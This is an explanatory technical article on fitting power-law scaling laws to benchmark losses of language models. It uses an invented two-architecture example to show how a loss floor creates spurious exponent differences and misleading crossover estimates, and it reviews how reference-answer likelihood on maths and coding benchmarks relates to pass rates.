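# Fitting power-law scaling exponents to benchmark losses, and comparing architectures by exponent

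## What is fitted: benchmark loss against parameter count

A neural scaling law is an empirical formula that relates a neural network's error to its size, the amount of training data, or the computation used to train it. Researchers use these laws to plan large training runs from small ones. Designers of new language models also use them to argue for their designs. They train the new design and an established one at a handful of sizes, fit a curve to each, and compare how steeply the curves fall. If the new design's curve is steeper, they infer that it will outperform the established one once both are large enough.

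A language model is a program that takes text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. A small research model has a few million parameters, and a large model has hundreds of billions. A model's architecture specifies which operations it performs, in what order and with what connections. The dominant architecture is the transformer. Another is the LSTM, an older recurrent network that processes text one token after another. Each architecture comes in many sizes, because a designer can widen its layers or stack more of them.

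Training adjusts the parameters to give a high probability to the token that comes next in a large body of text. The penalty for each token is its negative log-likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct token. The penalty is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for 0.5 and 2.30 for 0.1. The loss is the average penalty over many tokens, measured in nats.

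Researchers can compute the same quantity on a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with reference answers. Suppose a problem asks how many apples there are in three bags of four, and the reference answer is "3 x 4 = 12", which is five tokens. Instead of having the model write its own answer, the researcher feeds in the question and the reference answer, and records the probability the model gives each answer token based on the text before it. Suppose these probabilities are 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, so the model predicts the form of the answer well but the result badly. Their product, 0.0324, is the likelihood of the whole answer. Minus its natural logarithm is 3.43, and dividing by five gives a loss of 0.69 nats per token, about what a model would get by assigning each token a probability of one half. The benchmark loss is the average of this per-token loss over all the reference answers.

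Loss in nats per token depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so it is unfair to compare models with different vocabularies by it. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the formula for the usual fix, which is to divide the text's total loss in nats by its number of bytes and by the natural logarithm of 2. The apple answer has ten bytes, so its loss is 0.49 bits per byte.

### Why the loss and not the score

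Fitting the loss needs a justification, because people care about how many problems a model solves. Accuracy is hard to fit because most researchers can only afford to train a series of small models, which score at chance on hard multiple-choice tests and near zero on maths and coding. A line fitted to those scores has no useful slope. At some larger size, the scores rise sharply. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) called abilities emergent if small models lack them and larger models have them, and concluded that they cannot be predicted by extrapolating from small models alone.

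Part of the jump comes from the scoring. A larger model might give the final "12" in the apple problem a probability of 0.3 instead of 0.1 but still give a wrong number a higher probability. Accuracy is then unchanged, but the loss on this answer falls from 0.69 to 0.47. In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, traced the apparent jumps to the researcher's choice of metric. When they gave credit for each correct digit of a sum, the ability to add grew gradually with size, Quanta Magazine reported in 2024. Other scientists told the magazine that this did not fully rule out emergence, and the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists discontinuities that persist under continuous metrics. This dispute matters less for curve fitting than it might seem, because the method needs the loss, but not every ability,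 to change smoothly with size.

In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) compared the usual score with the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer per byte on 30 benchmarks. Their signal-to-noise ratio divides the spread between models trained on different data by the variation in a single model's result from one late checkpoint to the next. For models with one billion parameters, switching from the score to the loss raised the ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. They also checked how often two models with 150 million parameters ranked in the same order as two models with one billion parameters trained on the same two datasets. On GSM8K, the order matched 46 percent of the time when models were ranked by accuracy, which is no better than chance, and 77 percent of the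 time when they were ranked by loss.

Those models had the same architecture but different data, so the result applies to comparisons of architectures only by analogy. Extrapolation to a 13-billion-parameter model became more accurate on 73 percent of the benchmarks, but on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, the error rose from 7.6 to 27.8 percent.

In *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025), the losses of small models on HellaSwag and COPA correlated strongly with those of large models, even though the small models did no better than random guessing. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) fits accuracy directly instead, and had to leave out every run that scored less than five percentage points above chance because such results were too noisy.

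Comparing architectures by loss also requires that the same loss correspond to the same ability in each. The evidence for this is encouraging but narrow. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) plots pretraining loss against accuracy on several tasks for two kinds of transformer, one that normalises the signal before each layer's operation and one that normalises it afterwards, and all the points fall on a common trend. But these two architectures are similar, and a transformer and a recurrent network might not follow the same trend as closely.

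### The power law

Under a power law, multiplying one quantity by some factor always multiplies the other by a matching factor, wherever on the scale one starts. For a loss L and a parameter count N it reads

$$L = a\,N^{-b}.$$

The number b is the scaling exponent and a is the coefficient. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

$$\log L = \log a - b \log N,$$

which is the equation of a straight line if one plots log loss against log size. The slope of the line is −b. Its intercept, log a, is its height where log N is zero.

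The exponent b determines the fraction by which the loss falls when the parameter count N grows by a given factor. With b = 0.1, doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.1), or 0.933, a cut of about 7 percent, whether N goes from one million to two million or from one billion to two billion. Halving the loss takes 2^10, or about a thousand, times as many parameters. Real exponents for ordinary text are smaller still. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports an exponent of 0.076, so doubling N cuts the loss by about 5 percent. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) estimates that halving the loss takes about 10,000 times as many parameters.

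The intercept has a less direct meaning, because log N is zero only for a one-parameter model, which nobody builds. If N counts millions of parameters, a becomes the loss of a one-million-parameter model, and the slope stays the same. Comparisons depend on how high one line sits relative to another over the sizes that people train. If two architectures have the same exponent but different coefficients, their lines are parallel and one is better by the same percentage at every size. If the exponents differ, the lines cross somewhere, and beyond the crossing the steeper one has the lower loss. The appeal of a steep exponent depends on this crossover, which is predicted correctly only if both lines stay straight until they cross, and the crossing may lie far outside the range of the experiments.

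The fit also depends on which parameters are included in N. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embeddings, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. Models of different depth seemed to follow different trends when the embeddings were included, but nearly all fell on one line when they were left out.

### The loss floor and the training tokens

No model will bring the loss down to zero, because text is not fully predictable. Reference answers are no exception: a problem may have several good solutions, and a single solution several wordings, so that even an ideal predictor would be unsure of the next token. The loss that remains however large the model is the loss floor, E, and the part above it is the excess loss. With a floor, the law becomes

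$$L = E + A\,N^{-\alpha}.$$

Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, define the exponent as the constant slope of the logarithm of the excess loss over a finite range of scales. The total loss then flattens on log axes as it nears the floor E. Kaplan and colleagues knew that their trend had to flatten eventually, but they saw no sign that their models were approaching the floor and fitted a pure power law without one.

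Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added the length of training. Their formula, which other researchers call the Chinchilla form after the model that they built to test their conclusions, is

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where D is the number of training tokens. E stands for the unpredictability of the text itself. The second term is the shortfall of a perfectly trained model that has only N parameters, and the third is the shortfall that comes from stopping the training after D tokens. Their fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

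For a model with one billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.35 + 0.54 = 2.58 nats per token, about two thirds of which is the floor. Doubling the parameters while keeping the tokens the same cuts the second term by 21 percent, from 0.35 to 0.28, but cuts the whole loss by only 3 percent. The exponent of 0.34 from Hoffmann and colleagues describes only that second term, whereas the 0.076 from Kaplan and colleagues describes the whole loss, so an exponent is hard to interpret without knowing which formula it came from.

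The third term complicates any plot of loss against N alone, because the loss also depends on D. Researchers can keep D the same for every model size or raise it in proportion to N, which keeps the number of tokens per parameter constant, and the fitted slope depends on which they choose. In Hoffmann and colleagues' table of well-known models, GPT-3 had fewer than two tokens per parameter and Chinchilla had 20.

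The Chinchilla form is a convention that fits reasonably well, but Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) argue in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* that it often fits much worse than other methods and lacks theoretical support. They prefer to hold N or D constant and fit a one-variable law with its own floor. The replication attempt *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) disputes the confidence intervals that Hoffmann and colleagues attached to their estimates.

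### Residuals and R-squared

In a log-log fit, researchers estimate a pure power law by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the sizes and losses. They use ordinary least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. A residual is the measured log loss minus the value on the fitted line, so a residual of 0.05 means the loss is about 5 percent above the fitted value. R-squared is the share of the variation in log loss that the line accounts for, and it equals 1 when every point lies on the line.

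*How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) closely fits a single Chinchilla-type formula to 116 training runs of four related architectures, with an R-squared of 0.997 and a largest residual of 0.036 nats (measured in loss, not log loss). R-squared summarizes the size of the residuals but not their pattern, which can matter more. If the residuals drift in one direction as the models grow, the slope or the floor is changing, as Zhao and Ren point out, and extrapolating from the fitted line will give misleading predictions.

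A harder test is to train a model larger than any in the fit and compare its error with the prediction. *Pixel is All You Need* (2026) fitted the error per step of models that reason by generating images frame by frame, using sizes from 7.6 million to 130 million parameters. On text tasks the exponent was 0.360, and the error of a held-out model with 458 million parameters was 2 percent below the prediction. On a curve-tracing task the exponent was 0.340, and the large model's error was 8 percent above the prediction. Both are good results for a 3.5-fold extrapolation, but 8 percent is more than the error falls when parameters double at b = 0.1, and margins between architectures can easily be that small.

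### From ordinary text to benchmarks

Early scaling laws were all fitted to error on data of the same general kind as the training data. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang et al., 2017) covered translation, language modelling, images and speech, and fitted error against training set size, not parameter count. Its word-level language models had an exponent of about 0.066 whether they were LSTMs or another recurrent design, and in general a better architecture lowered the fitted line without making it steeper. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) fitted loss against parameter count for transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters on web text, and Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) fitted it against parameter count and training tokens together, using more than 400 models. Fits to benchmarks came later. OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) extrapolated the pass rate on a set of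 coding problems from much smaller runs, and Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) related the negative log-likelihood of correct benchmark answers to training compute, as a step towards predicting accuracy. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi et al., 2025) still described mathematical problem-solving and software engineering as under-explored. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) fits the full Chinchilla form to benchmark losses, with a separate floor and separate exponents for each of several benchmarks.

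## A worked fit of two architectures, from raw losses to exponents

The steps of a log-log fit are easiest to follow on a small set of numbers. The numbers here are invented. Suppose a researcher trains two architectures, P and Q, at five sizes each and measures these benchmark losses in nats per token:

| Parameters (billions) | Loss of P | Loss of Q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.755 | 0.603 |
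| 0.5 | 0.669 | 0.546 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.544 | 0.462 |
| 4 | 0.498 | 0.432 |

Q has the lower loss at every size, but P improves faster. Going from 0.25 to 4 billion parameters cuts P's loss by 34 percent and Q's by 28 percent. If both trends continue, P will overtake Q at some larger size, so the researcher fits a power law to each architecture to estimate that size.

### The slope and the coefficient

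The fit uses x = ln N, with N in billions, and y = ln(loss). Each doubling of N adds 0.693 to x, so the five sizes give x = −1.386, −0.693, 0, 0.693 and 1.386. These values have a mean of zero because 1 billion is the middle of the range on a log scale. If the mean were not zero, the researcher would centre the values by subtracting it from each one. The log losses for P are −0.281, −0.402, −0.511, −0.609 and −0.697, with a mean of −0.500. Those for Q are −0.506, −0.605, −0.693, −0.772 and −0.839, with a mean of −0.683.

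The fit minimises the sum of squared residuals,

$$\sum_i (y_i - c - m x_i)^2,$$

over the intercept c and the slope m. RIT's *Simple Linear Regression and Correlation (Devore Chapter Twelve)* (2019), a set of course notes from the Rochester Institute of Technology, derives the solution by setting the derivatives of this sum with respect to c and m to zero:

$$m = \frac{S_{xy}}{S_{xx}}, \qquad c = \bar y - m \bar x,$$

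$$S_{xx} = \sum_i (x_i - \bar x)^2, \qquad S_{xy} = \sum_i (x_i - \bar x)(y_i - \bar y).$$

Since S_xx depends only on the sizes, it is 4.805 for both architectures. S_xy is −0.720 for P and −0.578 for Q. Dividing gives slopes of −0.150 and −0.120, so the scaling exponents are 0.150 for P and 0.120 for Q. Because the mean of x is zero, each intercept is just the mean log loss, and the coefficients are e^(−0.500) = 0.607 and e^(−0.683) = 0.505. The fitted laws are

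$$L_P = 0.607\,N^{-0.150}, \qquad L_Q = 0.505\,N^{-0.120}.$$

Published comparisons use fits of this size. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues, 2026) minimises the same sum, without a floor, for three kinds of diffusion language model, which refine a whole passage in several steps instead of writing it one token at a time. It fits five points per architecture over a 17-fold range of training compute, compared with five points over a 16-fold range of parameters for P and Q.

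### What the coefficient means

P's coefficient, 0.607, is the value of its fitted line at one billion parameters. Counting N in single parameters instead of billions multiplies each coefficient by 10^9 raised to the power b, which gives 13.6 for P and 6.1 for Q. As a loss for a one-parameter model, 13.6 nats per token is worse than random guessing among 50,000 tokens, which gives a loss of 10.8.

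The ratio of the two coefficients also depends on the unit of N. P's coefficient is 1.2 times Q's when N is in billions and 2.2 times Q's when N is in single parameters. When N is in trillions, P's coefficient is smaller, 0.215 against 0.220, because the lines cross between one billion and one trillion parameters. A lower coefficient therefore shows only which line is lower where N equals one unit.

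The unit also affects how precisely a researcher can state the coefficient. The standard error of an intercept is

$$s\sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \frac{\bar x^2}{S_{xx}}},$$

where n is the number of points and s is the typical size of a residual, 0.0117 for P. With N in billions, the mean of x is zero and the 95 percent interval for P's coefficient runs from 0.597 to 0.617. With N in single parameters, the mean of x is 20.7, and the interval runs from 9.5 to 19.3. The line is the same line, but the second interval describes its height a long way to the left of any data.

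Errors in the slope and intercept are then strongly correlated. The data constrain the line best near their centre, so a slightly steeper line pivots there and ends up higher at the far left, where the intercept is. Gould's *χ^2 and Linear Fits* gives the covariance of the two estimates as proportional to minus the mean of x, and from this formula their correlation is −0.999 with N in single parameters. Raising P's exponent by 0.005 while keeping the line's centre fixed raises the coefficient from 13.6 to 15.0 but changes the fitted loss at the measured sizes by less than 1 percent, so two studies could report quite different coefficients for nearly the same curve. *Parameter estimates for simple linear regression are uncorrelated after mean-centering* (Soch, 2022) proves that centring x removes the correlation.

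### R-squared and the uncertainty of the exponents

Subtracting the fitted line from the log losses leaves these residuals:

| Parameters (billions) | Residual of P | Residual of Q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | +0.0111 | +0.0105 |
| 0.5 | −0.0059 | −0.0054 |
| 1 | −0.0109 | −0.0100 |
| 2 | −0.0049 | −0.0057 |
| 4 | +0.0106 | +0.0106 |

The largest is about 1 percent of the loss. To get R-squared, add up the squared residuals (SSE) and compare the total with the squared deviations of the log losses from their own mean (SST):

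$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{SSE}}{\mathrm{SST}}.$$

For P this is 1 − 0.000414/0.1084 = 0.996. For Q it is 1 − 0.000384/0.0699 = 0.995.

The standard error of the slope takes two more steps:

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{SSE}}{n-2}}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(m) = \frac{s}{\sqrt{S_{xx}}}.$$

The divisor is n − 2 because fitting the line estimates two numbers, the slope and intercept, which leaves three degrees of freedom from five points. The standard errors are 0.0054 for P and 0.0052 for Q. Multiplying them by 3.18, the value from Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom (it would be 1.96 for a very large sample), gives 95 percent intervals of 0.150 ± 0.017 for P and 0.120 ± 0.016 for Q.

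Gould points out that a researcher who knows the measurement noise can calculate this standard error before collecting any data, because the rest of the formula depends only on the model sizes chosen. Adding one model at 0.125 billion and one at 8 billion would raise S_xx from 4.8 to 13.5 and, at the same noise, shrink the standard error by 40 percent.

The two intervals overlap slightly, between 0.133 and 0.137, but the proper test compares the difference in exponents with its standard error. The difference is 0.030, and its standard error is the square root of 0.0054² + 0.0052², or 0.0075. The ratio is 4.0, and with six degrees of freedom a ratio that large would arise less than 1 percent of the time if the exponents were equal. By the usual standards, this is statistically significant evidence that P scales better than Q.

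### Where the fitted lines cross

The lines meet where the two fitted losses are equal. Setting a_P N^(−b_P) equal to a_Q N^(−b_Q) and solving for N gives

$$N_\times = \left(\frac{a_P}{a_Q}\right)^{1/(b_P - b_Q)}.$$

The logarithm of the ratio of coefficients is 0.183. Dividing this by the difference in exponents, 0.0296 before rounding, gives 6.19, and e^6.19 is about 489. So P should overtake Q at about 489 billion parameters, 122 times the size of the largest model in the fit.

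This estimate is fragile because it depends on an exponent whose denominator, the difference in scaling exponents, is small and uncertain. The 95 percent interval for that difference runs from 0.011 to 0.048. The crossing is at about 10 million billion parameters at the lower end and 46 billion at the upper end. Rounding also affects the estimate, since the table gives losses to three decimals and with more decimals the crossing would be at 475 billion.

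### How the data were made

Both architectures follow the same law with the same loss floor and the same exponent:

$$L = 0.30 + A\,N^{-0.30},$$

with N in billions, A = 0.30 for P and A = 0.20 for Q. The table rounds the results to three decimals and adds no noise. Q's excess loss is two thirds of P's at every size, so Q is always better and the curves never cross. At 489 billion parameters the true losses are 0.347 for P and 0.331 for Q. The fitted lines put both at 0.240, below a floor that neither architecture can go under.

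The spurious difference in slope comes from the floor. The slope of log loss against log size at a given N is

$$-\frac{d \ln L}{d \ln N} = -\frac{N}{L}\,\frac{dL}{dN} = \frac{\alpha A N^{-\alpha}}{L} = \alpha\,\frac{L - E}{L}.$$

The apparent exponent is the true exponent times the share of the loss that lies above the floor. At 1 billion parameters, half of P's loss is above the floor, so its apparent exponent is 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15. For Q the share is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which gives 0.30 × 0.4 = 0.12. Both apparent exponents fall as the models grow, because the floor makes up more of the loss. From the smallest size to the largest, P's falls from 0.181 to 0.119 and Q's from 0.151 to 0.092.

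If two architectures share a floor and a true exponent, the one with the higher loss always has the steeper line in a fit to raw losses, because a larger fraction of its loss is above the floor. P looked like it scaled better because its loss was higher. Barkeshli and colleagues report a distortion of similar size in real data, where leaving out the floor changed the exponent of the Pythia models by nearly a factor of two.

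A log-log fit gives a single exponent even when the slope changes with size. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) proves that, for a failure count that is a sum of several power laws, the fitted exponent lies between the local exponents at the two ends of the data, and the fitted line predicts too low a value everywhere beyond the largest size. A constant floor is a power law with an exponent of zero, so the same argument applies to P and Q and explains why both fitted lines end up too low on the right.

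### What the residuals gave away

The residuals of both architectures run plus, minus, minus, minus, plus. Noise would scatter them without a pattern, while a straight line laid across a curve that flattens leaves exactly this one. The amount of bending follows from differentiating the apparent exponent once more:

$$\frac{d^2 \ln L}{d(\ln N)^2} = \alpha^2\,\frac{E\,(L - E)}{L^2}.$$

For P at 1 billion parameters this is 0.09 × 0.25 = 0.0225. If we sample a parabola with that curvature at five sizes, each double the last, and fit the best straight line, the residuals are in the proportions 2, −1, −2, −1, 2, where one unit is 0.0054. The predicted residuals are therefore +0.0108, −0.0054, −0.0108, −0.0054 and +0.0108, very close to P's column in the table.

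The curvature is greatest when the floor makes up half of the loss, as it does for P at 1 billion. The example therefore shows the bend at its strongest for an exponent of 0.30, yet R-squared is still 0.996. P's log loss falls by 0.42 over the range, and the bend moves no point by more than 0.011. R-squared compares these two amounts, so the bend barely lowers it.

A much more extreme case is *Case Study --- Pontius Data*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which fits a straight line to 40 readings from a force-measuring device. R-squared rounds to 100.0 percent, but a plot of the residuals shows a clear curve, and adding a quadratic term cuts the average residual from 0.00183 to 0.00016. NIST could also test the line formally, because the device had two readings at each of its 20 loads. Per degree of freedom, the line's misfit was 215 times as large as the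 disagreement between repeat readings, which no curve can remove. A scaling study could run the same kind of test if it trained every size more than once with different random seeds. P and Q have one run per size, so a residual plot is the main check available. NIST's handbook page *How can I assess the sufficiency of the functional part* recommends such plots for judging the form of a model.

A held-out size can expose the bend too, if it is large enough. The interval for a new measurement at x is the fitted value plus or minus

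$$t\,s\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x - \bar x)^2}{S_{xx}}}.$$

At 8 billion parameters, P's line predicts a loss of 0.444, with an interval from 0.421 to 0.469. The true loss of 0.461 falls inside the interval, so the researcher would count the run as a success for the fit. At 16 billion, four times the size of the largest model in the fit, the line predicts 0.400, with an interval from 0.376 to 0.426. The true loss of 0.431 falls outside the interval, which shows that the line is wrong.

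### The parameter multiplier

There is a way of comparing P and Q that avoids most of this trouble, which is to ask how many times more parameters P needs to match Q's loss. Under the true law the floor is the same on both sides and cancels, leaving

$$A_P N_P^{-\alpha} = A_Q N_Q^{-\alpha} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{N_P}{N_Q} = \left(\frac{A_P}{A_Q}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

For these architectures, the parameter multiplier is 1.5^(1/0.30) = 3.9 at every size. Zhao and Ren invert the curve in the same way to find the resource needed to reach a target loss.

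The fitted lines give a different answer. Equating them and solving for N_P gives

$$\frac{N_P}{N_Q} = \left(\frac{a_P}{a_Q}\right)^{1/b_P} N_Q^{\,(b_Q - b_P)/b_P},$$

which now depends on N_Q. The multiplier is 4.5 when Q has 0.25 billion parameters, 3.4 when it has 1 billion and 2.6 when it has 4 billion, and it reaches 1 at the crossing. Anyone plotting it would see P steadily catching up, when in fact P is always the same factor behind.

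In the original table, P's losses at 1, 2 and 4 billion parameters are 0.600, 0.544 and 0.498, and Q's losses at a quarter of those sizes are 0.603, 0.546 and 0.500. P needs slightly less than four times as many parameters to match each of Q's losses, with no trend in the ratio. With parameter count on a log axis, P's curve is therefore Q's curve shifted to the right. The two architectures seemed to have different exponents because the researcher fitted different stretches of that curve. Fitting P on its three largest sizes and Q on its three smallest makes both fits cover the same range of losses and gives exponents of 0.134 and 0.135.

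Sahoo and colleagues report their results as compute multipliers. The diffusion models had slopes comparable to that of ordinary left-to-right models, so a single multiplier roughly describes each gap. Diffusion models needed about 14, 23 or 32 times as much compute to reach the same loss, depending on the type. Small errors in the loss produce larger errors in these multipliers because the loss curve is shallow. With an exponent of 0.15, a loss that is 1 percent too high makes the multiplier about 7 percent too large.

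### What the standard error leaves out

The test that favoured P was arithmetically correct, but it found a difference between two equal exponents. The standard error measures how much the slope would vary if the researcher repeated the experiment with fresh noise, assuming the true relationship is a straight line. These data had no noise beyond rounding, so the standard error came from the bend in the curve, which the formula treated as random scatter.

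Adding more models from the same range would make the fit more misleading, because the interval would narrow around an exponent that describes only that range. With 50 noiseless models spaced evenly over the range on the log axis, P's exponent would still come out near 0.15, but its interval would shrink from ±0.017 to about ±0.002.

The same goes for the band around an extrapolated line. It widens away from the centre of the data because the term (x − x̄)²/S_xx grows, but the widening does not allow for departures from the line. At 489 billion parameters, P's band runs from 0.215 to 0.267, while the true loss is 0.347. RIT warns that the stated uncertainty can miss a large error if the linear model does not hold over the wider range. Zhao and Ren draw a similar widening band for a scaling law and note that it is conditional on the floor and on the power law itself.

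*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that adding a constant c to every parameter count in the formula also bends the line, as a floor does. The local slope is then multiplied by N/(N + c), which is well below 1 for small models and close to 1 for large ones, so the fit again gives one exponent for a varying slope. If c were 0.05 billion, the factor would rise from 0.83 to 0.99 over the sizes in the table.

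Fitting the floor as well leaves the exponent ambiguous. If the researcher assumes that P's floor is 0.25, subtracts it from the losses and fits a line to the logarithm of what is left, the exponent is 0.26. With an assumed floor of 0.35, it is 0.36. Both curves match all five of P's losses to within about half a percent, so if repeated training runs varied by that much, the data would give no reason to prefer the true floor of 0.30. But at 489 billion parameters, the two curves predict losses of 0.322 and 0.376. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also warns that an error in the floor can distort the exponent.

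*Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) measured how much curves that fit almost equally well can disagree when extrapolated. In a synthetic dataset, two curves with floors both had fitting errors within 1 percent of the best possible, but at 300 times the compute of the largest run, they differed 74.6-fold in the compute required to reach the same loss. On four published datasets, the curves found that fitted at least as well as the standard procedure's differed in required compute by 14-fold to 146-fold, depending on the dataset. Part of that spread arises because the standard procedure, a local search from a grid of initial guesses, can miss the best fit. Its fitting errors were 2 to 180 percent above the minimum. The paper proposes an algorithm that finds a fit guaranteed to be nearly optimal and bounds the predictions of all near-optimal curves. The log-log fit avoids this ambiguity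 because its formulas give a single best line, but it requires fixing the floor at zero.

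## Likelihood of reference answers on maths and coding benchmarks

The losses of P and Q came from a formula. A researcher measures real losses by running a model over a benchmark's reference answers, which involves several choices. All of them can change the coefficient, and some can change the exponent.

### From a problem to a loss

Four benchmarks supply many of the reference answers for maths and code. GSM8K has 8,500 grade-school word problems and MATH has 12,500 competition problems, each with a written solution that ends in the answer. HumanEval gives the first lines of a Python function and a description of what it should do, and MBPP describes a short programming task in a sentence or two. The reference answer in both is a working program.

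The prompt, which is the text a model reads before the reference answer, usually starts with worked examples from the same benchmark that show what form an answer takes. Without them, a model has to spread its probability over bare numbers, paragraphs of working and blocks of code, so the loss partly measures how well it predicts the format. The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) presents a new architecture from the Intern-NCP team at Shanghai AI Lab and Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The team put eight worked examples before each GSM8K problem and three before each HumanEval or MBPP problem, and gave every model the same prompts. The same models would have different losses with other prompts.

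The next choice is how to average. Suppose a benchmark has two reference answers, one with 50 tokens at 0.2 nats each and one with 200 tokens at 0.6 nats each, so their total losses are 10 and 120 nats. Pooling the tokens gives 130/250 = 0.52 nats per token, which mostly reflects the long answer. Averaging the two per-token losses gives 0.40 and counts both problems equally. In their 2025 work on scaling laws for generated answers, Schaeffer and colleagues instead average the probabilities of the whole answers and then take the negative logarithm. That gives 10.7 nats, close to the first answer's loss, because the second answer is so improbable that it adds almost nothing to the average.

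Dividing the loss on a single answer by the answer's length multiplies every model's loss by the same constant, which changes the coefficient of a power law but not the exponent. When losses are averaged over many problems, the choice of average can also change the exponent, because losses on different problems fall at different rates as models grow and each kind of average weights the problems differently.

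The tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, also affects the coefficient. If it splits the same answers into 20 percent more tokens, the loss per token is 17 percent lower even though the model gives each answer the same probability. If an architecture uses one tokeniser at all sizes, this shifts its fitted line without changing the slope. The shift can still move a crossover a long way. If only P's tokeniser produced the extra tokens, the fitted lines of P and Q would cross at about 1 billion parameters instead of 489 billion. The Intern-NCP team avoids this effect by reporting its reference-answer losses in bits per byte.

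### Multiple-choice tests

A multiple-choice test needs one more step, because the model chooses among given options instead of writing an answer. The researcher scores each option, usually by its log-likelihood, and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For k options with scores s, Xie, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *InfiR*, a report on small reasoning models, use

$$P(c_i) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{s_j}}.$$

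The loss is minus the logarithm of this probability for the correct option. They found that it correlates with accuracy and improves steadily with model size.

However, normalising can hide progress. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 0.010 and the three wrong options 0.008, 0.006 and 0.006. The normalised probability of the correct option is 0.010/0.030, or one third. A larger model gives the correct option 0.020 and the wrong ones 0.028, 0.006 and 0.006, so the normalised probability is again one third. The raw loss falls from 4.61 to 3.91 nats while the normalised loss stays at 1.10, even though the small model ranks the correct option first and the larger model ranks a wrong one first.

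This happens often in real models. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) tracked individual questions from twelve benchmarks across five model families. On ARC Challenge, a school science benchmark, the log-likelihood of the correct option had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90 percent of the questions. After normalising, that was true of only about 40 percent, and converting to accuracy weakened the correlation further. A scaling law for normalised loss has to predict how the likelihoods of the wrong options change with model size, as well as that of the right one. Averaging over a whole benchmark smooths out much of this variation, which may be why Xie and colleagues saw steady improvement.

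### Reference likelihood and the share of problems solved

Maths and coding problems have no list of options, so the raw loss on the reference answer is available without this complication. Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) studied whether this loss tracks the number of problems a model solves. They used Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same text, with eight sizes from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. For each size they took eight checkpoints (copies saved during training), leaving out some heavily overtrained ones. Training compute, which they approximated as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, spanned about five orders of magnitude.

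They picked 128 problems at random from GSM8K and 128 from MATH, and measured pass-at-k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. For a problem with s correct answers among n samples, the estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-s}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k},$$

which is the share of all groups of k samples that contain a correct one. To go up to k = 10,000 they drew at least 16,384 samples per problem from every checkpoint, about 900 million in total. Computing the likelihood of a reference answer takes one pass through the text, so a reliable link between the two would save a great deal of work.

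They fitted three laws to the negative logarithm of the pass rate. The first uses only training compute C, the second uses parameters N and tokens D, and the third uses G, the average probability of the reference answers:

$$-\log \text{pass@}k = E_0 + C_0\,C^{-\alpha},$$

$$-\log \text{pass@}k = \mathcal{E}_0 + N_0 N^{-\beta} + D_0 D^{-\gamma},$$

$$-\log \text{pass@}k = \xi_0 + K_0\,(-\log G)^{\kappa}.$$

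Each k has its own constants. In the compute law on GSM8K, the exponent rises from 0.121 at k = 1 to 0.375 at k = 10,000, and the floor falls from about 2 to zero by about k = 100. On MATH at k = 10,000, the exponent is 0.58 and a floor of 0.45 remains, which they interpret as a sign of how hard the benchmark is.

That interpretation is doubtful. With natural logarithms, a floor of 2 at k = 1 means that no amount of compute would raise the pass rate on GSM8K above 14 percent. OLMo-3-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, solves 80 percent of GSM8K problems on its first attempt. The floor therefore comes from the Pythia models and their training text, or from the fit, not from the benchmark.

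### How close the fitted models had to be

To test the laws as forecasts, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted each law only to checkpoints below a compute cap and predicted the checkpoint that used the most compute, the 12-billion-parameter model after 300 billion tokens. They repeated this with increasingly higher caps. The compute law became reliable once the largest fitted checkpoint was within a factor of about 100 of the target's compute for k = 1 and k = 100, and within a factor of about 30 for k = 10,000. Its error in the negative log pass rate then levelled off at about 10 percent for the smaller values of k, but was much larger for k = 10,000, where the pass rate is close to 1 and its logarithm close to zero.

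The law in parameters and tokens fitted the data more closely but did not predict the target much better, and its five constants stabilised at similar distances. Within the fitted range, its errors were relatively large for the checkpoints with the most compute.

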